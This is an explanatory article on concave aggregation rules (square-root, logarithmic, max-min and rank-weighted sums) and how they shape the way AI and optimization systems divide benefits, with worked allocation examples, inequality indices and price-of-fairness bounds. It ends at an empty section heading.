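# Concave aggregation rules: how square-root, logarithmic and prioritarian sums change the way AI systems share benefits

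## What does it mean to add up benefits with a concave rule?

A concave aggregation rule combines the benefits that different people receive into one score, giving less weight to each additional unit of benefit the more its recipient already has. Economists have long used such rules to compare distributions of income. Network engineers use them to divide bandwidth, and some AI researchers now build them into systems that serve many people at once.

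An automated system needs a rule for adding up benefits whenever it must choose between outcomes that are better for some people and worse for others. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical logistics company whose software agent learns to maximize the number of completed deliveries. The total rises, but service to some places gets much worse than before, perhaps because parcels are easier to deliver where customers live close together. The agent has not malfunctioned, since the company asked it for the largest total.

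A stakeholder is any person or group whose benefit counts toward the score (a "user", when the system serves them directly). A benefit level measures how well off a stakeholder is under a given outcome; different fields call it utility, well-being, payoff or return. An aggregation rule combines all the benefit levels into a single score, and the system looks for the outcome with the highest score. In *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen and Hooker (2021) propose this approach as a general way to formalize fairness in AI, and they call the rule a "social welfare function", as economists do.

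The simplest aggregation rule is the plain sum, which this literature calls linear or utilitarian. Every unit counts the same, whoever gets it. A concave rule first applies a function to each benefit level, then adds the results. The function always rises, but gets flatter as it does. With the square root, for example, going from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum, while going from 99 to 100 adds about 0.05. A function that gets steeper, such as the square, would instead push an optimizer towards giving more to whoever already has most. Mo and Walrand (2000) write in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, a paper on sharing network capacity, that concavity "forces fairness between users".

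### The alpha family

Many of the concave rules in use belong to one family with a single adjustable number, alpha, which measures inequality aversion. For benefit levels u₁, …, uₙ the score is

Σ uᵢ^(1 − alpha) / (1 − alpha), when alpha is zero or more and not equal to 1

Σ log uᵢ, when alpha = 1

This looks like two formulas stuck together, but a single expression gives the slope of both. A sliver of extra benefit to someone at level u adds u^(−alpha) times that sliver to the score. At alpha = 0 the multiplier is always 1, which is the linear rule. At alpha = 1/2 it is one over the square root of u, so a little extra for someone at level 4 counts half as much as the same extra for someone at level 1. At alpha = 1 it is 1/u, and the function with that slope is the logarithm. (Dividing by 1 − alpha keeps the function rising when alpha exceeds 1 and the power turns negative; at alpha = 2,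 for instance, each person contributes −1/u.)

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) expresses alpha as an exchange rate. If person j is better off than person i, a gain of one unit for i offsets a loss of (uⱼ/uᵢ)^alpha units for j, leaving the score unchanged. This strictly holds only for small changes, so the figures here are illustrative. If j has 9 units and i has 1, the linear rule trades their benefits one for one. The square-root rule allows j to lose up to 3 units for each unit i gains, the logarithmic rule up to 9, and the rule with alpha = 2 up to 81.

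As alpha grows without limit, the alpha rules approach the max-min rule, which ranks outcomes by the benefit level of the worst-off person. Mo and Walrand proved that the solutions of the alpha rules approach the max-min solution. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) traces max-min to the philosopher John Rawls in 1971, and the logarithmic case, which engineers call proportional fairness, to Frank Kelly's 1997 work on communication networks. The same paper repeats a common complaint that people often cannot tell beforehand which alpha suits their problem.

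Maximizing a sum of logarithms is the same as maximizing the product of the benefit levels. Economists call this product Nash welfare and value it for the guarantees it gives when people divide goods.

### One comparison, worked through

Fan and colleagues give a small example that shows how these rules differ. One policy yields 10 units for the first user and none for the second, and another yields 4 for each. The table gives scores for both policies and for a third outcome, (10, 1), in which the second user gets 1 unit. Scores can be compared only within a row. The square-root row omits a constant factor of 2, which does not affect the rankings.

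| Rule | Alpha | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (10, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Square root | 1/2 | 3.16 | 4 | 4.16 |
| Logarithm | 1 | minus infinity | 2.77 | 2.30 |
| Max-min | infinity | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The linear rule ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4), since 10 is more than 8. The square-root and logarithmic rules both reverse that ranking. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so under the logarithmic rule no benefit to the first user, however large, can make up for leaving the second with nothing. Under the square-root rule, a zero adds nothing to the sum, so a large enough benefit to the first user can make up for it, and (x, 0) ranks above (4, 4) once x passes 16. Giving the second user a single unit is also enough to change the square-root ranking, since (10, 1) scores 4.16 and (4, 4) scores 4. The logarithmic rule still ranks (4, 4) above (10, 1).

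### Weighting by rank: the generalized Gini rule

The generalized Gini rule favours the worse off without using a curve. It multiplies the lowest benefit level by the largest weight, the next lowest by the next largest weight, and so on, then adds up the results. With weights of 2 and 1, the outcome (10, 0) scores 2 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10, and (4, 4) scores 2 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 12. The rule has the same two endpoints as the alpha family. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which credits the rule's axioms to John Weymark's 1981 work, points out that it approaches the linear rule as the weights become equal and max-min as all the weight moves to the worst-off person.

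A rank-weighted rule differs from a concave sum because each person's weight depends on their rank, and therefore on how well off everyone else is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) illustrates this with three people, weighted 3, 2 and 1 from worst off to best off. A choice would move Able from 50 to 54 and Baker from 100 to 90, leaving Rick unchanged. If Rick is at 70, the change raises the score from 390 to 392. If Rick is at 10, the same change lowers it from 230 to 228. Rick's level therefore determines whether the change counts as an improvement, even though the change doesn't affect him. This cannot happen with a sum of concave functions, because Rick's term is the same before and after and cancels out. Philosophers and economists use the term separability for this independence from the levels of unaffected people.

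Max-min is awkward too, because it ranks an outcome with everyone at 1 above an outcome with one person at 0 and everyone else at 100. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points this out and calls it debatable, which seems reasonable.

### The Pigou-Dalton principle

The usual test of whether a rule favours equality is the Pigou-Dalton principle. Under this principle, transferring benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided that none is lost, their order does not reverse, and no one else is affected. A linear rule fails the test because the transfer leaves the sum unchanged, so the rule ranks the two outcomes as equal.

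With any strictly concave function, the total score rises when a better-off person gives to a worse-off one without ending up below them. Suppose the worse-off person has a, the better-off person has b, and the transfer is d units, with a + d no higher than b − d. The receiver goes from a to a + d, and the giver goes from b to b − d. These intervals are the same length, but the receiver's is lower on the scale, where a strictly concave function rises more, so the receiver's term rises by more than the giver's falls. In a four-person example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a transfer of 3 units turns (10, 2, 25, 5) into (7, 5, 25, 5). Under the square root, the receiver's term goes up by 0.82 and the giver's goes down by 0.52.

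The generalized Gini rule also passes if its weights strictly decrease. Max-min passes only in part, because a transfer between two people who are both above the minimum doesn't change its score.

The Pigou-Dalton principle covers only transfers that lose nothing. Moving from (10, 0) to (4, 4) takes 6 units from one user and gives only 4 to the other, so the principle doesn't rank the two outcomes. Their ranking depends on how strongly the function curves. For any positive alpha below about 0.24, the rule is strictly concave and satisfies the principle, but still ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4).

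### From a score to a measure of inequality

The scores in the table are hard to interpret because a sum of square roots has no natural unit. We can instead report the equally distributed equivalent, which is the benefit level that would produce the same score as the actual outcome if everyone had it. If g is the function inside the rule, the equivalent e solves n × g(e) = g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ). For (10, 0), the equivalent is 5 under the linear rule (the ordinary average), 2.5 under the square root, and 0 under the logarithm (in the limit, since the logarithm of zero is not finite). For (4, 4), it is 4 under every rule. Within the alpha family, the equivalent is always some kind of mean: arithmetic at alpha = 0, geometric at alpha = 1, and the minimum at infinity.

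The British economist Anthony Atkinson built his inequality index on this quantity. Aaberge (2017) and sixteen co-authors, in a tribute to Atkinson, call his 1970 paper the starting point for modern analysis of the subject, and add that Serge-Christophe Kolm had reached similar ideas independently in 1969. The index, as *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains it, is the proportional gap between the mean and the equally distributed equivalent:

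Atkinson index = 1 − (equally distributed equivalent / mean)

For (10, 0) under the square root, the index is 1 − 2.5/5, or one half. Half the total, shared equally between the two users, would give the same score. Rearranging the formula shows that the equivalent equals the mean multiplied by one minus the index. A concave rule therefore trades off the average benefit, which raises the equivalent, against inequality, which lowers it.

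The index depends on alpha as well as the data, so it includes a value judgement, which Atkinson meant to make explicit. For (10, 1), it is 0 under the linear rule, 0.21 under the square root, 0.43 under the logarithm and 0.82 under max-min.

Two other measures of spread need no alpha. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two people drawn at random (the same person may come up twice), divided by twice the mean. It is 0 when everyone has the same and comes close to 1 when one person in a large population has everything. Jain's index comes from a technical report on shared computer systems by Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*. It divides the square of the total by n times the sum of the squares:

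Jain's index = (Σ xᵢ)² / (n × Σ xᵢ²)

The two run in opposite directions, which can trip up a reader who moves between papers: perfect equality is 0 for Gini and 1 for Jain. Suppose three people receive 1, 3 and 5 dollars. Jain's index is 81/105, or 0.77. The average gap is 16/9 dollars and the mean is 3, so the Gini coefficient is 0.30. Jain, Chiu and Hawe's own example has 20 dollars to distribute among 100 people. Twenty cents each scores 1. Two dollars each for ten people and nothing for the other ninety scores 0.10, which they read as a scheme that is fair to 10% of the people. (The Gini coefficient there is 0.90.)

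Neither measure depends on the total amount of benefit. Both give a perfect score whether everyone gets 4 or everyone gets 1, so an optimizer with Jain's index as its only goal could reach the top score by giving each person the same tiny amount. Researchers mostly use these indices to check how evenly a system has shared benefits after it has maximized something else.

### Two kinds of flattening

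So far a benefit level has been just a number. In practice a system usually hands out something else, such as money, loans, computing time or attention, and the calculation can include a curve in two separate places.

Concavity can enter at two steps. The first is the step from resources to well-being. Each further dollar brings a person less well-being, so a hundred dollars does more for someone with nothing than for a millionaire. The second is the step from well-being to the score. Society, or whoever designs the system, may give less weight to a further unit of well-being when it goes to someone who is already doing well. Prioritarianism is the moral view that defends this second weighting. The philosopher Derek Parfit keeps the two steps apart in *Equality or Priority?*. In his examples, a rise from 99 to 100 benefits a person as much as a rise from 9 to 10, so he warns that these units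 cannot be equal quantities of resources.

Diminishing returns from money to well-being are enough to spread money around, even under a linear rule. Suppose well-being is the square root of dollars, and a linear rule has to divide 100 dollars between two people who have nothing. Giving it all to one of them yields 10 units of well-being, while an even split yields about 7.07 each, or 14.14 in total, which is the maximum. The rule maximizes total well-being, and the split is equal only because both people get the same well-being from a given sum. If the first person got twice as much well-being from any given sum, the same rule would give that person 80 dollars and the other 20, and the first person would end up with four times the other's well-being.

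When well-being is concave in money and the rule is concave in well-being, the two effects compound. Suppose one person has 16 dollars, another has 1 dollar, and well-being is the square root of dollars. A linear rule then counts a marginal dollar 4 times as much for the poorer person. A square-root rule adds up fourth roots of dollars, so it counts a marginal dollar 8 times as much for the poorer person.

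You can't tell from a formula alone why it is concave. A sum of square roots of dollars could be a linear rule applied to people for whom money has diminishing returns, or a concave rule that treats money itself as the benefit. Chen and Hooker avoid this ambiguity by using two functions. The first converts each stakeholder's resources into utility, and can be concave where returns diminish. The second combines the utilities. In their mortgage example, the fact that a loan may do more for a poorer applicant belongs in the first function, and any further preference for disadvantaged applicants belongs in the second.

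The word "utility" makes this confusion more likely. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome urges philosophers to stop using it for a person's good, because economists also use it for a number that merely represents her preferences. When economists derive that number from her choices between gambles, it may already be a concave function of how well off she is. A designer who then takes its square root could be applying a concave function twice.

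## How does an optimizer divide a fixed budget under each rule?

Suppose a tutoring service has 100 hours to share between two students who both start from zero. Each hour produces 4 units of benefit for Ana and 1 for Ben, however many hours they have already had. The service hands out hours but applies its aggregation rule to the benefits. Each rule in the alpha family implies a particular split of the hours, and some of the splits are less equal than one might expect from a rule that favours the worse off.

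### The share formula

In general, a system divides a budget B among its users. User i receives xᵢ units of the resource and turns each into aᵢ units of benefit, so that uᵢ = aᵢxᵢ. Call aᵢ the user's productivity. (The word implies no merit. Someone may get little out of an hour of tutoring because of illness or a noisy home.)

Consider what a sliver of extra resource adds to the score if it goes to user i. Each unit of resource creates aᵢ units of benefit, and each unit of benefit counts uᵢ^(−alpha), the slope of the rule at that user's level. The score therefore rises at the rate

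aᵢ × uᵢ^(−alpha) = aᵢ^(1 − alpha) × xᵢ^(−alpha)

At the best division, this rate must be the same for everyone. If it were higher for Ana than for Ben, moving a few minutes from Ben to Ana would raise the score, so the division could not have been the best one. Setting the rates equal and solving for xᵢ gives

xᵢ = B × aᵢ^((1 − alpha)/alpha) / Σ aⱼ^((1 − alpha)/alpha)

Each user's share is proportional to productivity raised to the power (1 − alpha)/alpha. The size of the budget doesn't affect the percentages. Every user with positive productivity gets something, because the rule's slope grows without limit as a user's benefit approaches zero.

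Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026) prove the same formula for alpha between 0 and 1 in *Fair Prophets*. They study a decision maker who must divide a budget among requests that arrive one at a time. They use the formula as a benchmark because it gives the division that someone who could see every request in advance would choose.

The linear rule needs separate treatment because at alpha = 0 the exponent would require dividing by zero. Each hour adds 4 to the linear score if Ana gets it and 1 if Ben does, however many hours each already has, so the optimizer gives Ana all 100 hours. The table shows the split under the other rules.

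| Rule | Alpha | Hours (Ana, Ben) | Benefits (Ana, Ben) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 100, 0 | 400, 0 | 400 |
| Square root | 1/2 | 80, 20 | 320, 20 | 340 |
| Logarithm | 1 | 50, 50 | 200, 50 | 250 |
| Alpha = 2 | 2 | 33, 67 | 133, 67 | 200 |
| Max-min | infinity | 20, 80 | 80, 80 | 160 |

The square-root rule still favours the more productive user. Ana gets four times as many hours as Ben, and each hour benefits her four times as much, so she ends up with 16 times his benefit. If each student got 50 hours, she would have only 4 times his benefit. The square-root rule therefore spreads benefits more evenly than the linear rule, but less evenly than an equal split of the hours. Smaller values of alpha favour Ana even more. At alpha = 1/4, she gets more than 98 of the 100 hours, although that rule is also strictly concave.

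The logarithmic rule gives every student the same number of hours, so students who gain more per hour benefit more. The logarithm of aᵢxᵢ is log aᵢ + log xᵢ, so productivity aᵢ only adds a constant that doesn't depend on how the hours are divided. A service could therefore follow the rule in this setting without data on how much each student gains per hour.

It is debatable whether that is a strength. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* points out that a standard axiomatic argument for the logarithm assumes that stretching or shifting one person's benefit scale doesn't change the ranking of outcomes. This assumption arguably rules out the comparisons between people needed to judge fairness. In the tutoring example, the rule gives Ana and Ben 50 hours each without accounting for Ben getting a quarter as much from his hours as Ana gets from hers.

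Ben, who gains less from each hour, receives more hours than Ana only when alpha is above 1. At an even split, Ana's next hour creates 4 times as much benefit as Ben's, but she already has 4 times his benefit, so each extra unit of hers gets 1/4^alpha the weight of his. These two effects cancel at alpha = 1, the logarithm, which is why the switch comes there. Under the square root, her next hour adds twice as much to the score as his, and at alpha = 2 it adds a quarter as much.

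Dütting and colleagues describe the same switch in terms of substitution. When the parameter is below 1, high benefits in one place can make up for low ones elsewhere. Above 1, the smallest benefits dominate the score. In their example with two people whose productivities are 1 and 2, the linear rule gives the whole budget to the more productive person, while max-min gives two thirds of it to the less productive one.

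Multiplying each share by productivity shows that benefits are proportional to aᵢ^(1/alpha). *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) points out that it is unclear how to interpret alpha in practice. This formula helps by translating alpha into a gap in benefits, which people can debate more easily than an abstract number. If a designer thinks it acceptable for Ana, who is 4 times as productive as Ben, to end up with 8 times his benefit, the matching alpha is log 4 / log 8, or 2/3. The translation works only when benefits are proportional to resources and everyone starts from zero.

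### Costs, diminishing returns and groups

A unit of resource often costs more to provide for some people than for others. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, solve this version for a single budget. If a unit costs cᵢ and yields rᵢ units of benefit, then, leaving aside a factor for group membership, person i receives an amount proportional to

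cᵢ^(−1/alpha) × rᵢ^((1 − alpha)/alpha)

Multiplying by cᵢ gives the money spent on person i, which is proportional to (rᵢ/cᵢ)^((1 − alpha)/alpha). This is the same share formula, with productivity measured as benefit per dollar. The logarithmic rule therefore spends the same money on everyone, and a patient whose care costs twice as much per unit gets half as many units.

The same pattern appears in computer networks. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) describes a line of links shared by short connections, which use one link each, and long connections, which use them all. In a network with three links of capacity 1, one short connection on each and one long connection across all three, a unit of speed on the long connection uses three times as much capacity as a unit on a short one, so the linear rule gives the long connection nothing. The square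 root gives it a speed of 0.1 and each short connection 0.9. The logarithm gives it 0.25 and each short connection 0.75, so the long connection uses 0.75 units of capacity across the three links, the same as each short one. Under max-min, every connection runs at 0.5.

Diminishing returns make these splits less extreme, but the switch still happens at alpha = 1. Suppose benefit is productivity times the square root of hours, and Ana is still 4 times as productive as Ben. The linear rule then gives her about 94 of the 100 hours instead of all of them, and the square-root rule gives her about 72 instead of 80. The logarithmic rule still divides the hours evenly, because productivity still only adds a constant.

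Wang and Chen's formula has a group factor because they apply the alpha rule twice, first to the people within each group and then to the group scores. At alpha = 1 and alpha = 2, this gives the same result as applying the rule once to individuals. At other values the results differ, and the difference can be large. Suppose a budget of 12 units is divided among nine equally productive people, eight in one group and one in another. An ordinary square-root rule gives everyone 1.33 units. The two-level rule, which applies the same square root again to the group scores, gives 1 unit to each member of the large group and 4 to the person alone.

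Errors in estimating productivity also affect the division. Wang and Chen used data on 48,784 patients to simulate dividing a healthcare budget according to each patient's predicted benefit. They compared a prediction model trained only for accuracy with models trained partly or wholly to produce good divisions. At alpha = 2, with their largest model, the best method of training for good divisions cut the score lost to wrong predictions by about 7% compared with training for accuracy alone. At alpha = 0.5 and 1.5 the advantage disappeared. They attribute this to the allocation being more sensitive to errors at larger alpha.

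That explanation fits poorly with the formula. If the model doubles its estimate of one patient's productivity, that patient's share relative to others in the same group doubles at alpha = 1/2 but falls by only about 30% at alpha = 2, so the division changes less at alpha = 2. Each mistake probably lowers the score more at alpha = 2, because that rule penalizes very low benefits heavily.

### When the steepness makes no difference

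So far everyone has started from zero. Now suppose Ben starts at a benefit level of 10 and Ana at 40, an hour adds 1 unit for either of them, and the service has 20 hours. Every strictly concave rule gives all 20 hours to Ben. Even after the last hour he is at 30, below Ana, so each hour adds more to the score if it goes to him. An alpha of 0.01 gives the same split as an alpha of 100. Under the linear rule, every split is equally good because the total is always 70.

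With 50 hours, Ben gets the first 30, which bring him level with Ana, and they share the remaining 20 equally. The percentages now depend on the size of the budget, because Ben gets all of the smaller budget but 80% of the larger one. Singh, Kanich and Kash (2026) observe in *Effect of Resources on the Efficiency-Fairness Tradeoff for Allocation Problems* that researchers often assume a fixed pool of resources, while real organizations have to argue for more or plan for cuts. An organization that expects a larger budget can't just scale up its current division.

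The result also depends on counting the students' starting levels. If the service scores only the benefits of its own tutoring, both students start from zero in the calculation. Every strictly concave rule then splits the 20 hours evenly, so raising alpha would not help Ben catch up.

Steepness matters again when an hour given to Ben adds less total benefit than an hour given to Ana. Suppose Ben and Ana still start at 10 and 40, but each hour now adds 1 unit for Ben and 2 for Ana. The linear rule gives Ana all 20 hours, as does every concave rule with alpha up to 1/3. The square root gives Ben 6.7 hours and the logarithm gives him 15. He gets all 20 once alpha reaches about 2.4. The logarithm no longer divides the hours evenly, because Ben starts so far behind.

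### Choices that cannot be divided

Many decisions don't allow such fine adjustment. An online service, for example, might have to choose one ranking formula or default setting for all its users. Suppose one policy gives 60 users a benefit of 10 and the other 40 a benefit of 1, while a second policy gives all 100 users a benefit of 6. The unequal policy scores higher under the linear rule, by 640 to 600, but the equal policy scores higher under the square-root rule, by 245 to 230.

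The table gives the unequal policy's equally distributed equivalent, the benefit that would produce the same score if everyone received it. The optimizer chooses the equal policy when this figure is below 6. The last column shows how many of the 100 users would have to get 10 instead of 1 for the optimizer to choose the unequal policy under each rule.

| Rule | Equivalent of the unequal policy | Choice | Users at 10 needed for the unequal policy to win |
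|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6.40 | Unequal | 56 |
| Square root | 5.28 | Equal | 68 |
| Logarithm | 3.98 | Equal | 78 |
| Alpha = 2 | 2.17 | Equal | 93 |
| Max-min | 1.00 | Equal | 100 |

All four concave rules in the table make the same choice here, as would any rule with an alpha above about 0.19. But if 70 users stood to get 10 instead of 60, the square-root rule would switch to the unequal policy and the logarithmic rule would not. A designer who tests a system on only one decision may therefore miss that the rules choose differently in other cases.

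Selecting people for a loan or a job interview is another all-or-nothing choice. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) proves that a decision maker who can select a fixed number of people gets the highest score by choosing those whose selection would each add the most to it. This works because each person's contribution to the score depends only on that person's own level before and after selection.

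Suppose two applicants compete for one place, which would raise one of them from 4 to 9 or the other from 1 to 4. Under the linear rule, the gains are 5 and 3, so the better-off applicant gets the place. Under the square-root rule, both gains are 1, so the applicants tie. Under the logarithmic rule, the gains depend on ratios, and the worse-off applicant gets the place because 4/1 is larger than 9/4.

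Chen and colleagues also model a whole population in which a protected group starts at a lower level. Raising alpha shifts selections towards that group. In one scenario, however, selection would harm a third of the group, as when people lose their homes after failing to repay a mortgage. The share of the group selected therefore approaches two thirds as alpha rises and goes no higher. A rule that only required equal selection rates would not account for that harm.

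Taking the largest additions to the score first can fail when people cost different amounts to help. Chen and Hooker give the example of a hospital with a limited budget choosing which patients to treat, where treatments differ in cost and in the healthy years of life they add. Suppose the budget is 10, one patient's treatment costs 6 and adds 7 to the score, and two other patients' treatments each cost 5 and add 5. Treating the first patient adds 7 and leaves 4, which isn't enough to treat anyone else. Treating the other two adds 10. The optimizer therefore has to compare combinations of patients, which can become hard when there are many patients.

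### Small changes and local weights

For small changes around existing benefit levels, a concave rule acts like a weighted sum. If each person's benefit changes by a small amount dᵢ, the score changes by approximately

Σ uᵢ^(−alpha) × dᵢ

Each person's weight is the slope of the rule at their current level, so the ratio of two people's weights is the rate at which the optimizer trades one person's benefit for the other's.

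Suppose Ana's benefit is 100 and Ben's is 25, and a software update would add 3 to hers and take 1 from his. Under the square root, Ben's weight is twice Ana's, so her gain counts as 3, his loss counts as 2, and the update raises the score. Under the logarithm, his weight is four times hers, so his loss counts as 4 and the update lowers the score.

These weights can mislead when changes are large. Suppose a different update would add 60 to Ana's benefit and take 24 from Ben's. With the square-root weights of 1 and 2, this looks like an improvement, since Ana's weighted gain is 60 and Ben's weighted loss is 48. But Ben would fall from 25 to 1, and the square root's slope gets much steeper as his benefit shrinks, so the actual sum of square roots drops from 15 to about 13.6.

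A designer also can't calculate the weights once and use them in place of the curve. In the original tutoring problem, the square-root rule gives Ana 80 hours and Ben 20, with benefits of 320 and 20. At those levels, Ben's weight is 4 times Ana's. If we fix the weights at 1 for Ana and 4 for Ben, an hour adds 4 to the weighted sum whichever student gets it, so every split of the 100 hours scores 400. If Ben's weight is slightly above 4, the best split gives him all the hours, and if it is slightly below 4, Ana gets them all. The weights have to change with the benefit levels for the optimizer to settle on 80 and 20, and some methods for training AI agents recalculate them as learning proceeds.

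## How much total benefit can be lost by spreading it?

The tutoring service could produce 400 units of benefit for Ana and Ben together, but under the logarithmic rule it produces only 250. The missing 150 units are 37.5% of the largest possible total, and that percentage is the rule's price of fairness in this problem. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, introduced the measure:

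price of fairness = (largest possible total − total under the rule) / largest possible total

They asked how high the price can go when we know little about a problem except the number of stakeholders, n. Their main theorem makes two substantial assumptions. The first is convexity: if two outcomes are possible, so is any blend of them, with everyone getting the matching average of their two benefit levels. The second is that every stakeholder would reach the same maximum benefit if the system served that person alone. Given both, Bertsimas and colleagues proved these limits on the share of the total lost:

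Logarithmic rule: at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n

Max-min rule: at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

Some problem actually reaches the max-min limit for every n. The same holds for the logarithmic limit when n is a perfect square.

In their 2012 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues extended the result to the whole alpha family. The share of the total that survives is never less than the smallest value, for x between 1 and n, of

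(x^(1 + 1/alpha) + n − x) / (x^(1 + 1/alpha) + (n − x)x)

The table gives the largest possible losses according to these formulas.

| Stakeholders | Square root | Logarithm | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| 4 | 18% | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 32% | 44% | 64% |
| 100 | 64% | 81% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 94% | 99.6% |

For large n, the paper simplifies the formula to 1 − Θ(n^(−alpha/(alpha + 1))). The Θ (theta) means that, in the worst case, the surviving share shrinks at the same rate as n^(−alpha/(alpha + 1)), up to a constant factor. With 1,000 stakeholders, that power of n is 0.1 for the square root, 0.03 for the logarithm and 0.001 for max-min. The surviving shares in the table are roughly two to four times as large because they include the constant factor.

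### What causes the loss

Suppose a clinic has 30 hours of nursing time and nine patients. A full course of care is worth 1 unit to any patient, and a partial course is worth the same fraction of a unit. Three patients each need 10 hours for a full course, and the other six each need 30.

The linear rule gives the three quick patients full courses and the other six nothing, for a total of 3. The logarithmic rule gives everyone the same number of hours, enough to give each quick patient a third of a course and each slow patient a ninth. The total falls by 44% to 1.67, because two thirds of the hours go to the slow patients, who benefit a third as much from each hour. This is the largest loss the theorem allows for nine people. The square-root rule reduces the total by 27% here, and max-min reduces it by 57%.

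The loss depends on how many people need far more resources than the others, as well as on how much more they need. Suppose instead that the clinic has 80 hours, eight patients need 10 hours each, and the ninth needs all 80. The square root now loses about 1% of the largest total and the logarithm about 10%, but max-min still loses 44%. Max-min requires everyone to benefit equally, so the ninth patient gets 40 hours and everyone gets half a course. If we add more quick patients and increase the clinic's hours and the ninth patient's needs in proportion, the logarithmic rule's loss shrinks towards zero, while max-min's grows towards one half.

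The ninth patient gets half a course under max-min, but only a ninth of a course under the logarithm and one sixty-fifth under the square root. A second theorem by Bertsimas and colleagues compares the worst-off stakeholder's benefit under an alpha rule with the level that max-min would guarantee. They call the shortfall, as a fraction of that level, the price of efficiency, and in the worst case it is 1 − Θ(n^(−1/alpha)). With 1,000 stakeholders, the worst off may keep on the order of a millionth of the max-min guarantee under the square root, a thousandth under the logarithm, and 3% at alpha = 2. Raising alpha therefore improves the guarantee for the worst off but allows a larger loss in the total.

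### When the assumptions fail

We can safely assume that everyone has the same maximum benefit if the numbers only express each person's preferences, because we can then rescale them. We can't rescale years of life or minutes of delay this way, because the sizes of those numbers are meaningful. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, by Ding and co-authors, works out the exact worst case for any set of maximum benefits. It also lowers the limit for the logarithmic rule when the maximum benefits are equal and n is not a perfect square. For two people, the limit falls from 8.6% to 6.7%.

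The worst case is much worse when people's maximum possible gains differ. Under both rules, the share of total benefit lost can come arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/n for n people, which is 50% for two people and 89% for nine. The loss approaches this limit when one person could gain far more than everyone else. The logarithmic rule may then give that person only 1/n of what they could have had, and the others gain too little to make up the difference. In the tutoring service's case, Ana could gain four times as much as Ben, and the loss of 37.5% is the largest that the new formula allows for two people with that ratio.

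The max-min part of this result applies only to a version of max-min that compares what fraction of their own maximum benefit each person gets. The tutoring service compared plain benefit levels, and its max-min split lost 60%, more than the 50% limit. Before relying on the theorem, a designer has to check which version the system uses.

Without convexity, there may be no useful limit on the loss. Suppose a machine can serve one of two people well, for a benefit of 1, or both badly, for 0.01 each. Under either the logarithmic or the max-min rule, it serves both badly, which loses 98% of the possible total. Tossing a coin to decide whom to serve well would restore convexity, provided that the rule counts expected benefits. Each person's expected benefit would then be 0.5, and nothing would be lost on average.

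Spreading benefits can also reduce the total when items can't be divided. In *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019) assumed that each person values the whole collection of items at 1 and any bundle at the sum of its items' values. In the worst case with n people, the logarithmic rule preserves on the order of 1/n of the maximum total benefit, compared with 1/√n when goods are divisible. With two people, the largest possible loss is between 15% and 20% under the logarithmic rule and exactly a third under the max-min rule.

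Some of that loss is avoidable. A weaker fairness condition requires only that nobody would prefer another person's bundle after removing some single item from it. Divisions chosen by the logarithmic rule always meet this condition, but other divisions can meet it while losing less of the total benefit. *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2020) showed that, in the worst case for n people, the best such division keeps a share of the maximum total benefit on the order of 1/√n. For 100 people, that is about a tenth rather than a hundredth, ignoring constant factors.

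### Delayed flights

In real problems, the loss is often smaller than in the worst case, and the 2012 paper tests this on air traffic. When bad weather cuts capacity, the US Federal Aviation Administration has to divide landing and take-off slots among airlines. At the time, it assigned them in the order of the original schedule. Researchers had proposed schedules with about 10% less total delay, but no one had put them into practice, partly because the proposals did not settle how airlines would share the gains.

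Bertsimas and colleagues used historical data from two days of severe weather to model four airlines with about 4,000 flights at 54 airports. They measured an airline's benefit as the minutes of delay it saved compared with the existing policy, counting each minute of delay in the air as one and a half minutes on the ground. On May 13, 2005, the linear rule saved 4,230 minutes in total, but one airline got none of them. On July 27, 2006, the same rule saved no minutes for two of the airlines.

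The paper then repeats the exercise with each flight's delay multiplied by its number of passengers. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so the maximum benefits were no longer equal. The table compares the losses on the 2005 day, calculated from the published savings, with the worst cases from the 2012 formulas.

| Rule | Loss, counting flights | Worst case | Loss, counting passengers | Worst case |
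|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 5% | 18% | 14% | 26% |
| Logarithm | 7% | 25% | 23% | 37% |
| Alpha = 2 | 8% | 30% | 27% | 44% |
| Max-min | 9% | 36% | 31% | 53% |

When delays were counted by flight, even max-min lost less than a tenth of the total savings. The airline that had received nothing got 802.5 minutes under the square root and 967.5 under max-min. Counting by passenger instead roughly tripled the losses, with the same weather, flights and rules. An hour's delay on a full plane then counted for more than an hour's delay on a half-empty one, so giving every airline equal savings reduced the total by more.

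The paper nevertheless recommends choosing alpha from the worst case, partly for a political reason. A trade-off curve based on past days depends on which days are included, and the airlines would fight over the selection. The table shows how restrictive this caution can be. With four equal airlines, a regulator willing to accept a loss of up to 20% would have to stop at an alpha of about 0.6 to be safe. On the flight data, that regulator could have gone all the way to max-min and lost 9%.

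### Large random problems

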